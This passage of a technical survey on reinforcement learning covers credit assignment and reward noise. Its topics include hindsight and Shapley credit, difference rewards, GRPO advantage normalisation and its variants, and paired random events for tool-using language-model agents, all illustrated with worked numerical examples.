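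To see where the difference comes from, suppose the agent receives a reward of 5 in the first case. REINFORCE produces an update of +2.5 or −2.5, depending on which action the agent took. But the reward is weak evidence of which action that was, since it raises the probability of the better one only from 50% to 55%. R-HCA multiplies the reward by this 0.05 shift, so its update is about 0.25, which equals the true gradient. Its updates never have the wrong sign in this example.

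The comparison gives R-HCA a perfect hindsight model, which assigns the better action a higher probability after a high reward and so already encodes which action is better. A real agent has to learn this from the same noisy rewards, so the fiftyfold reduction in variance does not mean that the agent needs fifty times fewer episodes.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that, with a perfect model, R-HCA never has higher variance than COCOA in one-step tasks or in tasks that give a reward only at the end. In other tasks R-HCA can have higher variance, because COCOA's noisy immediate term may happen to offset noise in the later rewards.

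#### When actor-critic methods do better

With learned hindsight models, the results depended on the task. In one test, only the first of 50 actions mattered. The final reward depended on that action, and every step before the last gave a random reward several times as large. R-HCA learned faster than COCOA in this test, and both beat actor-critic methods.

A second test varied the noise and the delay separately. The agent moved a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but the paddle froze after a set number of steps. The agent received a reward of 1 for catching the fruit and −1 for missing it, and each step before the end added or subtracted a random amount. When that amount was 1.5 and the paddle froze after 4 of the 39 steps, the actor-critic method failed almost completely, while R-HCA did well. When the paddle stayed free until the end, the two methods performed about equally. With random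 amounts of only 0.5, the actor-critic method was best at nearly every delay.

Actor-critic methods also did well when useful feedback followed soon after each action. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, all the reward-based methods came close to the best possible score, and the actor-critic method got there slightly faster. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the actor-critic method did far better than any hindsight method. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the hindsight model failed to identify which action caused a given reward because the reward combines speed, tilt and contact with the ground.

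Hindsight models also go out of date whenever the policy changes, because the probability that a given action preceded a reward depends on how often the policy chooses that action. The agent therefore usually has to train the model on recent episodes only.

### Rerunning an episode with some actions replaced

Duplicate bridge removes the luck of the deal. As Zinkevich and colleagues describe it, several pairs play the same cards against the same opponents, and each pair's score counts only in comparison with the others. A simulator can do something similar for a single agent by rerunning an episode with different actions and the same chance events.

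In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim divide the result of such reruns among all the actions of an episode. They replace a set of actions with new ones from a reference policy, usually the agent's current policy, and record how much the return falls. Because the effect of replacing one action depends on which others have already been replaced, they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an action's effect over every possible order of replacement.

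Suppose an agent acting at random in the small problem takes the skill branch, picks the right last action and earns 1. If reruns replace only the choice of branch, half of them stay on the skill branch, keep the right last action and earn 1. The other half go to the luck branch and earn 0.5 on average, so the expected return is 0.75, a fall of 0.25. The table gives the fall at each replacement for both orders.

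| Order of replacement | Fall from replacing the branch | Fall from replacing the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, then last action | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Last action, then branch | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Average (credit)** | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The advantages in this episode were 0 for the branch and 0.5 for the last action. The Shapley value gives the branch some credit because it was the better choice in this episode when followed by the right last action.

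Li, Lee and Bareinboim set four criteria for causal credit and argue that their method meets all of them. Actions that did not affect the outcome should get no credit, and actions that did should get some. If two actions had equal effects, the one whose alternative was more likely under the reference policy should get more credit. If their alternatives were equally likely, the one with the larger effect should get more. The credits also add up to the difference between the actual return and the return with every action replaced.

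They also argue that the credits leave the expected policy gradient unchanged. This does not quite hold in the small problem. On the skill branch, the right last action always gets a credit of 0.375 and the wrong one −0.375, while their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. The expected update for that action therefore points in the right direction but is only three quarters of the correct size.

The method also leaves some luck in the credit for a single episode. If the agent wins the toss on the luck branch, its last action correctly gets no credit, but its choice of branch gets 0.25 because switching branches would give up a toss it has already won. After a lost toss, the choice gets −0.25. Li, Lee and Bareinboim report more credit for the first action on the skill branch than on the luck branch in their version of the problem, but this calculation gives the opposite order for successful episodes.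 White and Bowling noticed a similar weakness in an earlier method for blackjack, which compares a player's winnings with those of a standard strategy on the same cards. That method reduced the standard deviation fiftyfold but penalized good decisions too heavily when they turned out badly.

The reruns also hold chance only partly fixed, because the simulator reuses a recorded chance event as long as the state and action match the original episode, and otherwise draws a new one. Noise therefore cancels best when a rerun stays close to the original.

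#### Results in two test problems

The main test, SkillLuck, extends the small problem to 100 steps and adds random noise to every reward. Li, Lee and Bareinboim combined their credits with PPO and compared this with plain PPO, REINFORCE and eight other methods for assigning credit. Without noise, several of the other methods did as well or better. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, three times the largest reward, the combined method outperformed all of them. Rerunning each episode once doubled the simulator steps per episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes to learn.

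The second problem, a combinatorial lock, tests delay instead of noise. The agent has to choose the correct action at every step of a chain to get the full reward. At any step it can take a shortcut that ends the episode and gives about half the reward. Every method started with one successful episode in its memory, so the test measured how well each could learn from a success rather than find one. All the other methods failed on chains of 15 steps or more, while the new method continued to work on longer ones. To do this, it also needed a scheme that replays the parts of episodes with the largest credits more often. Its performance fell on the longest chains, where random replacements almost always break the correct sequence.

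On the lock, the method used 16 reruns per episode, so it needed fewer episodes than the methods it was compared with but not fewer simulator steps. It also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which rules out most work with real customers. Both tests have few states, and Li, Lee and Bareinboim leave Atari games and simulated robots to future work.

The choice of reference policy also affects the credits. In a puzzle where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal, a random reference policy spreads the credit almost evenly over the 13 steps. If the reference policy walks toward the goal but ignores the walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, and picking up the key and opening the door get much more.

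### Other agents as a source of luck

Other agents can add as much noise to a reward as the environment does. Suppose ten support assistants share a reward equal to the number of tickets they solve in an hour, and each independently solves its one ticket half the time. Each assistant contributes 0.25 to the total variance of 2.5, so 90% of the variance in its reward comes from the other nine. White and Bowling's poker formula doesn't solve this problem because its skill term combines the actions of all players, so an opponent's blunder counts as skill for the player who profits from it.

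David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a remedy called the difference reward. Each agent receives the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without that agent:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

In the example with ten assistants, this is 1 if the assistant solves its ticket and 0 if it doesn't. The method is more useful when the agents' work overlaps. Suppose three assistants each choose one of three tickets, worth 5, 3 and 1, and a ticket counts only once however many assistants answer it. Alpha and Beta both choose the ticket worth 5, and Gamma chooses the one worth 3.

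| Assistant | Ticket | Team reward | Team reward without this assistant | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Beta | 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Gamma | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

If Alpha switches to the ticket worth 1, the team's reward rises from 8 to 9, and Alpha's difference reward rises from 0 to 1. When Alpha switches tickets, both rewards always change by the same amount, because the subtracted term is a baseline that depends on the other agents' choices but not on Alpha's.

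Difference rewards do not add up to the team's total. Here the three differences sum to 3, and the total is 8. A rule that shares out the whole total can create worse incentives. If Alpha and Beta each received half of the 5 for their shared ticket, Alpha would earn 2.5 by staying and only 1 by switching, although switching is better for the team.

*DeltaTrace* describes a related method, COMA, which averages over one agent's possible actions while the other agents' actions stay fixed. COMA therefore does not have to define what the team would earn without that agent. If Alpha's colleagues choose as before, the team earns 8 when Alpha picks the ticket worth 5 or 3, and 9 when it picks the ticket worth 1. If Alpha chooses each ticket equally often, the average is 8.33, so its credit is +0.67 for the ticket worth 1 and −0.33 for either of the others.

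Both methods require working out what reward the team would have received if one agent had acted differently. This is easy for a single round of simultaneous choices with a known reward rule, but over a longer period, agents react to one another. If Alpha closes an urgent ticket at nine, Beta will choose a different one at ten. Removing Alpha from the records while leaving Beta's later choice unchanged would treat that choice as outside Alpha's control, although Alpha helped cause it.

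## Prompt effects and environment luck in language model training

The trainer of a language model can sample many answers to the same prompt and compare their rewards. Anything that the prompt alone adds to the reward is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which relies on this comparison and which many trainers now use for reasoning models.

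### Group-relative advantages

For each prompt, the model generates a group of G responses, often 8 or 16. A reward model or an automatic checker gives each one a reward, and the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation come from the rewards of that group. The trainer applies this number to every token of the response.

If the reward is c + uᵢ, where c depends only on the prompt and uᵢ depends on the response, then the group mean is c + mean(u), and subtracting it removes c from the numerator. The denominator doesn't depend on c either, because adding a constant to a list of numbers doesn't change their standard deviation. So c cancels exactly in every group, however small, whereas in a plain policy gradient it cancels only on average.

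A baseline averaged over different prompts doesn't have this property. In the support example, if the customer's mood is part of the prompt, the batch mean is about 5.5, the same constant baseline that gave half of the updates the wrong sign. The group mean removes the mood's effect on the reward. If both replies to a cheerful customer are useless, the group mean gives them no credit, while the batch mean reinforces both.

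Many implementations of PPO also normalise advantages over a whole batch. They rely on a learned value function to remove the prompt's effect beforehand, and any part of the effect that the function fails to predict remains in the advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that the mean and standard deviation are noisy when a trainer computes them on small minibatches.

### Offsets in reward models

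Tasks such as creative writing have no automatic checker, so trainers often use a reward model, a network that learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt q as

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂)

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would change neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct.

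According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a set of scores that fits the preferences exactly is unique up to an additive constant. This holds only if the comparisons connect all the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code. Such data can't determine whether a poem should score higher than a program. Likewise, when people compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own undetermined constant. A network computes all the scores with shared parameters, so the constants aren't completely arbitrary, but the preference data can't correct them.

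Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a poetry prompt at 6 and 7, and two answers to a coding prompt at 1 and 2. GRPO compares answers only to the same prompt, so only the 1-point gap within each pair affects learning. If the baseline were the batch mean of 4, both poems would get positive credit and both programs negative credit. The difference in scores between the two prompts would also mislead a trainer who discards every response below a fixed score, or who treats a rise in average reward as progress when the share of poetry prompts has gone up.

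### Division by the standard deviation

Group-relative advantages remove the prompt's effect on the level of the rewards, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the group's weight depend on the prompt. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is correct with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies the signal by 2.0 when the pass rate is 0.5 and by 4.6 when it is 0.95 or 0.05. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

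The signal these multipliers scale is smaller on very easy prompts, so those prompts don't necessarily get the largest updates. The table shows the expected update for a prompt with a single parameter of its own and a large group.

| Pass rate | Multiplier | Update without division | Update with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 4.6 | 0.048 | 0.218 |

Without division, the update for the evenly balanced prompt is 5.3 times as large as the update for the easy one. Division reduces this ratio to 2.3.

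Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version for groups of any size. If k of G responses are correct, the GRPO update is

(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average score of correct responses − average score of incorrect responses)

where "score" means ∇log π. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Dr. GRPO uses its square instead. In the limit of large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average pass rate, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Both quantities are highest when the model solves every problem. When it can't, GRPO accepts a lower average pass rate in exchange for gains on prompts near the extremes.

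Bay and Yearick tested how much this matters on real problems using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates measured for an 8-billion-parameter model. With very large groups, division would raise the share of the total update that comes from problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, division raised that share only from 14.3% to 17.0%. In the same simulation, GRPO brought the initially hardest quarter of prompts to an average pass rate of 99%, compared with 88% without division. The simulated policies had one parameter per prompt, so training on one problem could not affect performance on another.

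The shift is smaller in small groups because many groups at the extremes are unanimous. If every response gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. This happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, which averages 44% over Big-Math for groups of eight. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found that the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in training. The DAPO method discards unanimous groups and samples new ones. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead asked the model to write two deliberately wrong answers for each such group. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on problems it had solved eight times out of eight averaged 41.2 on eight benchmarks, compared with 38.7 for ordinary GRPO.

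Looking only at mixed groups also distorts the advantages. With a pass rate of 0.95, a correct answer is 0.05 better than average. But in a mixed group of eight, at most seven answers are correct, so the group mean is at most 0.875 and a correct answer gets an advantage of at least 0.125. If advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation, the zeros from unanimous groups balance this out on average, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the distortion but doesn't remove it.

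#### Evidence for and against the division

The case against dividing by the group's standard deviation is clearest when rewards are continuous scores. A group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 contains one much better answer, while a group with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 contains three similar ones. Normalisation gives both groups advantages of about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which gives this example, replaced the division with a fixed scaling factor. The model's reward then rose faster and peaked higher. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate computers, also leaves out the division, on the grounds that it amplifies noise in groups where nearly all attempts succeed or fail.

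Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain this by modeling each reward as true quality plus noise. When the answers are similar in quality, most of the standard deviation is noise, and dividing by it makes that noise as large as a real difference in quality would be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary chat prompts with scores from a reward model. Leaving out the division raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on the creative writing prompts of ArenaHard from 61.1% to 68.1%. On mathematics problems with an exact checker, the division made little difference.

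Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give the main theoretical argument for continuing to divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The pass rate of a very easy or very hard prompt changes slowly and smoothly as the parameters change, so the trainer can safely take a larger step there. The standard deviation is small for these prompts, so dividing by it enlarges the step automatically. They prove that this improves a bound on training speed if the average standard deviation is below 0.4, but the proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer per question, and prompts whose gradients don't interfere with one another. In their experiments on mathematics problems, dividing by the standard deviation beat the alternatives in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mainly in the middle of training, but they found no statistically significant difference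 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Their rewards contain no noise, so these results don't conflict with those of Li and colleagues.

A compromise is to subtract the group mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every group then gets the same multiplier, so small reward differences within a group stay small relative to those in other groups. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) uses this version because, without division, changing the scale of the rewards changes the size of every update. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common techniques for training reasoning models, found a clear advantage for the batch's standard deviation over the group's. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing,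 and found the batch version only marginally better.

Niu and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by replacing the scores with ranks, evenly spaced from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. This makes training less sensitive to reward models whose scores vary widely in range, and it improved results in most areas of a writing benchmark. But ranks don't preserve near-ties either, since scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 become 0, 0.5 and 1.

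### Luck within a group

Group-relative advantages remove only the effects on reward that all responses to a prompt share, so luck that differs between responses remains. When a language model acts as an agent, one attempt may run into a server failure that another doesn't. A simulated customer may also start one conversation cheerful and another gloomy, even though the prompt is the same.

Suppose the support assistant trains with such a simulated customer and sends both replies equally often. The reply contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 to the rating and the mood contributes 2, which gives a combined standard deviation of √(0.25 + 4), or 2.06. If all the conversations had the same mood, normalisation would divide by 0.5 and raise the reply's contribution to 1. With varying moods, it divides by 2.06, so the reply contributes only 0.24 and the mood contributes 0.97. If the assistant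 sends only useful replies, only the mood varies, and normalisation gives it a standard deviation of 1. This would happen even if the mood moved the rating by only a hundredth of a point.

Division scales the signal and noise within a group by the same number, so it leaves their ratio unchanged but changes the group's weight relative to other groups. Signal from groups with a lot of luck gets less weight, which can help. Division does harm when a group's responses are equally good and only a little luck separates them, because that group then gets as much weight as one with real differences.

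Grading errors can give equally good attempts different advantages. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, but the checker wrongly marks one as a failure. After normalisation, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35, although there is no difference between them to learn from. If the checker has a 10% chance of rejecting each correct answer, 57% of groups with eight correct answers will contain both accepted and rejected answers.

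### Pairing attempts on the same random events

These figures come from *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), which tests a remedy for luck within a group. In a simulator, the trainer can give every attempt in a group the same random events, with new events for each group, while the model still samples its actions independently. This technique is called common random numbers in simulation. Kahn and Marshall described it in 1953, and one version of TRPO used it to compare actions from the same state.

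Sakib ties each random draw to an event, identified by the tool, the record it acts on and how often the agent has already made that call. Two attempts rarely make the same calls in the same order, so a single shared list of random numbers would soon give them different numbers for the same call. If two agents both request order 17 for the first time, they get the same fault, even if one has done more beforehand. The wording of a request doesn't affect the draw, so an agent can't escape a fault by rephrasing. The consequences may still differ, because an outage or rate limit also depends on what each agent did earlier.

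Pairing makes it easier to compare rewards. Let σ²_env be the part of the reward's variance that the shared events explain and σ²_pol the rest. The variance of the difference between two attempts is

independent events: 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol)

shared events: 2σ²_pol

In the support example, sharing the mood reduces this variance from 8.5 to 0.5. Sakib defines the luck share as σ²_env divided by the total variance, which is 94% here. The rest includes cases where an agent's choices determine whether it survives a fault, so it doesn't measure skill alone.

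Pairing also leaves the expected gradient unchanged if each attempt's baseline is the average reward of the other attempts. With the ordinary group mean as the baseline, the expected gradient is scaled by the usual factor of (G − 1)/G, with or without pairing.

This guarantee doesn't extend to advantages divided by the group's standard deviation. In forecasting, for example, all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome, which the model can't control. Suppose rain has a 90% chance, the model's forecasts lie close to 90%, and the reward is minus the squared error. A slightly higher forecast gains a little if it rains and loses nine times as much if it stays dry. Rain is nine times as likely, so the two effects cancel on average, and accurate forecasts stay where they are. Normalisation makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so the more frequent gains outweigh the losses and the forecasts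 rise above 90%. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this kind of bias for GRPO and finds that it leads to overconfidence.

#### When pairing reduces the noise in the gradient

A less noisy comparison of rewards doesn't always produce a less noisy gradient. Sakib derives an exact condition for a checker that sometimes marks a correct answer as wrong but never the reverse. When the events are shared, the checker either works for the whole group or rejects every correct answer in it. Using the group mean as the baseline and no division, pairing reduces the gradient's variance exactly when

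E‖g‖² < (1/G²) E[ Σ rᵢ ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖² ]

Here g is the group's update without grading errors, rᵢ is 1 if attempt i actually succeeded and 0 otherwise, Sᵢ is the attempt's score ∇log π, and S̄ is the group's average score. Shared errors either keep or remove the whole update, so the noise they add depends on the update's size, whereas independent errors remove individual successes, so the noise depends on how much the successes' scores differ from S̄.

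If the scores all have the same length and point in unrelated directions, pairing helps in any group with at least two successes. If they point in the same direction, pairing can hurt. In Sakib's counterexample, a policy with one parameter chooses a right and a wrong action equally often, in groups of eight with a 10% error rate. Pairing reduces the variance of the reward differences by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450, but more than doubles the variance of the gradient, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. All the correct attempts push the parameter the same way, so losing a whole group's update is worse than losing one attempt.

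The counterexample depends on an error that multiplies the reward by zero. If luck only adds to the reward, as mood does in the support example, sharing it removes it from the update. Independent luck would add noise to the update without changing its average, so when luck is additive, pairing always reduces the variance of the unnormalised gradient unless the scores in a group are all identical.

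#### Results with a tool-using agent

Sakib trained a language model with 2 billion parameters to work in a simulated back office, where it used thirteen tools to change addresses, cancel orders and issue refunds. In one condition, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary error, an outage or out-of-date data. About three quarters of episodes had at least one fault. In another condition, the tools worked but the checker rejected 10% of correct results. Each comparison used three pairs of training runs with 100 updates each, and advantages were divided by the standard deviation. The table gives the average of the three runs. Success is measured without grading errors, and differences were calculated before rounding.

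| Condition and measure | Paired | Independent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, average success during training | 62.9% | 59.2% | +3.7 points |
| Tool faults, final success | 66.8% | 61.8% | +5.1 points |
| Grading errors, average success during training | 86.4% | 86.2% | +0.3 points |
| Grading errors, final success | 89.4% | 88.0% | +1.4 points |

Before all but one of the runs, Sakib registered that success would require an average gain during training of at least 3 points and a gain in every pair. Neither the runs with tool faults nor those with grading errors met this criterion. With tool faults, the average gain was large enough, but one pair showed a loss of 0.2 points, and the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to +7.8. The final success rate in these runs improved in all three pairs, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. With grading errors, the interval ran from −2.9 to +3.3 points,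 so a modest effect in either direction is possible. Models trained without any grading errors reached 89.9%, so the errors did little lasting damage for pairing to prevent.

The mechanism itself worked as predicted. With independent grading errors, 55.8% of groups in which every attempt succeeded contained a false contrast, close to the predicted 57%, while no paired group did. At the start of training, the luck share with tool faults was 33–38%. Sakib also measured gradients at eight checkpoints from two of the paired runs with tool faults. Pairing reduced the variance of the unnormalised gradient at every checkpoint, by 21–30% for grading errors and 40–63% for tool faults. With normalised and reweighted advantages, which are closer to those used in training, it reduced the variance in 15 of 16 comparisons.

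It is unclear why this didn't lead to a clearer gain in learning. One possible reason is that pairing makes the rewards within a group less varied, since a severe set of faults can make every attempt fail. With tool faults, just over half of the paired groups had identical rewards and so produced no update, compared with about 13% of the independent groups. Three pairs of runs are also too few to measure a small effect. When Sakib used different hardware to repeat one of the paired runs with grading errors, average success during training was 90.2% instead of 85.2%. That difference is much larger than the 0.3 points between paired and independent runs in that condition.

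Sakib did not test simulated users. A trainer could give each conversation in a group the same simulated customer, with the same hidden mood and random seed, but the customer's later messages would depend on the assistant's replies, so the conversations would share only some of the luck. With real customers or outside servers, the trainer can't repeat the events at all. The learned models of Kim and colleagues might be a substitute, because they don't require the trainer to reset a simulator or observe the random events directly, but they have so far been tested only on small problems.

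### Normalising several rewards separately

Trainers often add several rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that GRPO then loses information about how far apart the totals are. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second response earns both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same.

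Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

Aᵢ = (r₁ᵢ − mean(r₁)) / std(r₁) + (r₂ᵢ − mean(r₂)) / std(r₂)

It then normalises these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the example, the response that earns one reward still gets +0.71 and the response that earns both gets +1.41 before the batch step.

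Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In the tool-use test, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and used the correct format in 80.7% of cases with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 points and correct formatting by 0.6 points.

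In mathematics, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% on AIME, a set of competition problems, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, scoring 29.4%, while GRPO reduced it to 10.8% and scored 23.1%. In programming with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 3 points on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses were less often too long.

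GRPO would also distinguish a total reward of 1 from a total of 2 if it didn't divide by the standard deviation. But in the tool-use test, the model trained this way never produced the correct format, although its accuracy was only about a point below that of ordinary GRPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, the correctness reward probably dominated the updates.

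In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) independently tested GDPO on science questions with rewards for accuracy and format. Compared with GRPO on the summed rewards, GDPO's overall score was 3.5 points higher for one model, 0.1 points higher for another, and 0.7 points lower for the largest. Their formula for GDPO applies the final normalisation within each group instead of over the batch, which would remove part of the distinction the method is meant to preserve. Their results may therefore understate its benefit.

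#### A small uncontrolled reward under GDPO

Another consequence follows from the GDPO formula, though Liu and colleagues do not report it. Because GDPO normalizes each reward separately, a tiny reward has as much influence as a large one, even if the policy doesn't control it. For example, a company might add a speed bonus of up to 0.01 to the main reward, with the bonus depending only on how busy the server is. Two responses get main rewards of 0 and 1, and the wrong one runs at a quiet moment, so it gets the larger bonus.

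| | Wrong response | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0 | 1 |
| Speed bonus | 0.01 | 0 |
| GRPO advantage (sum, then normalise) | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Normalised main reward | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Normalised speed bonus | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| GDPO advantage | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, the bonus barely changes the total reward and doesn't affect the advantages, but under GDPO it cancels the main reward completely. The final step can't restore the signal, because the advantages in every group sum to zero, which makes the batch mean zero too. If the correct response had received the bonus instead, its advantage would have been +1.41, twice the usual amount. When both cases are equally likely, the average update is still correct, but the model learns nothing from half of these groups and the other half count double.

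GRPO has a similar weakness only when the main rewards are tied. If both responses are correct, they differ only in the bonus, and either method turns a difference of 0.01 into one of 1.41 before any batch normalisation. All the rewards in Liu and colleagues' experiments depended on the response, so their gains don't show how GDPO behaves with a reward the policy can't control. Shrinking the bonus before it is normalised doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. To reduce the bonus's effect, a trainer has to weight it after normalising it, or leave it out.

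## How uncontrolled reward can change a policy anyway

The zero-mean result applies to the average of many plain gradient updates, all computed from the same policy. Real training changes the policy after every update, and many methods also filter, clip or rescale rewards, so uncontrolled reward can cause a lasting change in behaviour.

### Large steps and early commitment

Suppose the support assistant starts by sending both replies equally often, and the company trains it with no baseline and a step size of 0.5. The first customer is cheerful, receives a useless reply and gives it a 7. The update changes θ by 0.5 × 7 × (−0.5) = −1.75, which cuts the probability of the useful reply from 0.50 to 0.15. With the other three combinations of mood and reply, the probability would have become 0.32, 0.73 or 0.88. The average of all four is 0.52, a slight improvement, but training applies only one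 of these updates and continues from the resulting policy.

When the probability of a useful reply is 15%, the assistant seldom sends one, so it gets little evidence that this reply is better. If every useless reply from then on earns its average rating of 5, there is a 49% chance that the next ten customers all receive useless replies, which would lower the probability of a useful reply to 3%. After a thousand more customers, there is still an 8% chance that the assistant has never sent a useful reply.

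Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour and show that variance alone can't explain it. The variance of the gradient is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the minimum-variance one give the same variance. They compared these two baselines on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that strongly favoured the worst action. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. With the lower one, policies quickly became deterministic, and some settled on the second-best action. Even the minimum-variance baseline sometimes led to the second-best action, because it can fall below that action's reward of 0.7, and the action then gets positive credit every time it is tried.

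These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which in this problem divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. A plain gradient takes smaller and smaller steps as a policy repeats itself, but the natural gradient doesn't, so a policy can lock in a mistake for good. For two actions worth 1 and 0, a fixed baseline b below zero and a starting parameter θ₀ of at most zero, Chung and colleagues prove that

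P(worse action forever) ≥ (1 − e^θ₀) (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

The policy has at least a 38% chance of never choosing the better action if that action starts with a probability of 27% (θ₀ = −1), the step size α is 0.5 and the baseline b is −1. A baseline of −1 has the same effect as adding an uncontrolled reward of 1 to every episode and using no baseline. In 100 runs with this baseline at each of three step sizes, 5% of runs settled on the worse action with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

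Chung and colleagues prove that the plain gradient eventually leads the policy to the better action in this problem, although in practice the policy could stay near the worse one for a long time. They also show that the natural gradient finds the best action with any bounded baseline if the trainer samples every action often enough and corrects for the altered sampling. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient also finds the best action when the baseline is the state's value. The natural gradient's variance is unbounded with or without that baseline, so the paper concludes that the baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive.

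#### When the baseline lags behind

A learned baseline can be too low for a while even if it is accurate in the long run. Suppose the company uses a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new rating, and a price cut makes every customer 3 points happier. The baseline needs about 22 customers to close 90% of the gap, and until then every reply gets extra credit. If the assistant sends both replies equally often and the step size is 0.5, the first customer's 3 extra points alone raise the probability of whichever reply that customer got from 0.50 to 0.68.

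A price rise that makes customers 3 points unhappier has the opposite effect. For a while, the assistant becomes less likely to repeat whatever it has just done, even if the reply was useful. This slows learning but makes the assistant less likely to get stuck. A group mean in language model training can't lag in this way, because the trainer computes it from the current responses.

#### How noise shifts the average result

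Even noise that averages zero can change the expected behaviour of a policy after an update. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give the approximate size of this effect. Let f be any smooth function of the parameters, such as the probability of a useful reply. Zero-mean noise in the gradient changes the expected value of f by about

(η²/2) × trace(H Σ)

where η is the step size, H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

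With a single parameter, the effect depends on which way f curves. When the assistant sends the useful reply 90% of the time, a decrease in θ lowers that probability more than an equal increase raises it, so noise lowers it on average. With a step size of 0.5 and a baseline that accounts for mood, one update raises the expected probability by 0.0035. If the baseline is the overall average rating, the gain is 0.0009, so mood noise removes about three quarters of the improvement. With a step size of 0.05, it removes about 8%. When the useful reply has a probability of 10%, f curves the other way, and noise raises that probability on average.

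### Selecting episodes by their outcome

Some methods keep the episodes with the highest returns and train the policy to imitate them. The cross-entropy method, for example, makes the best episodes more likely regardless of how large their returns are.

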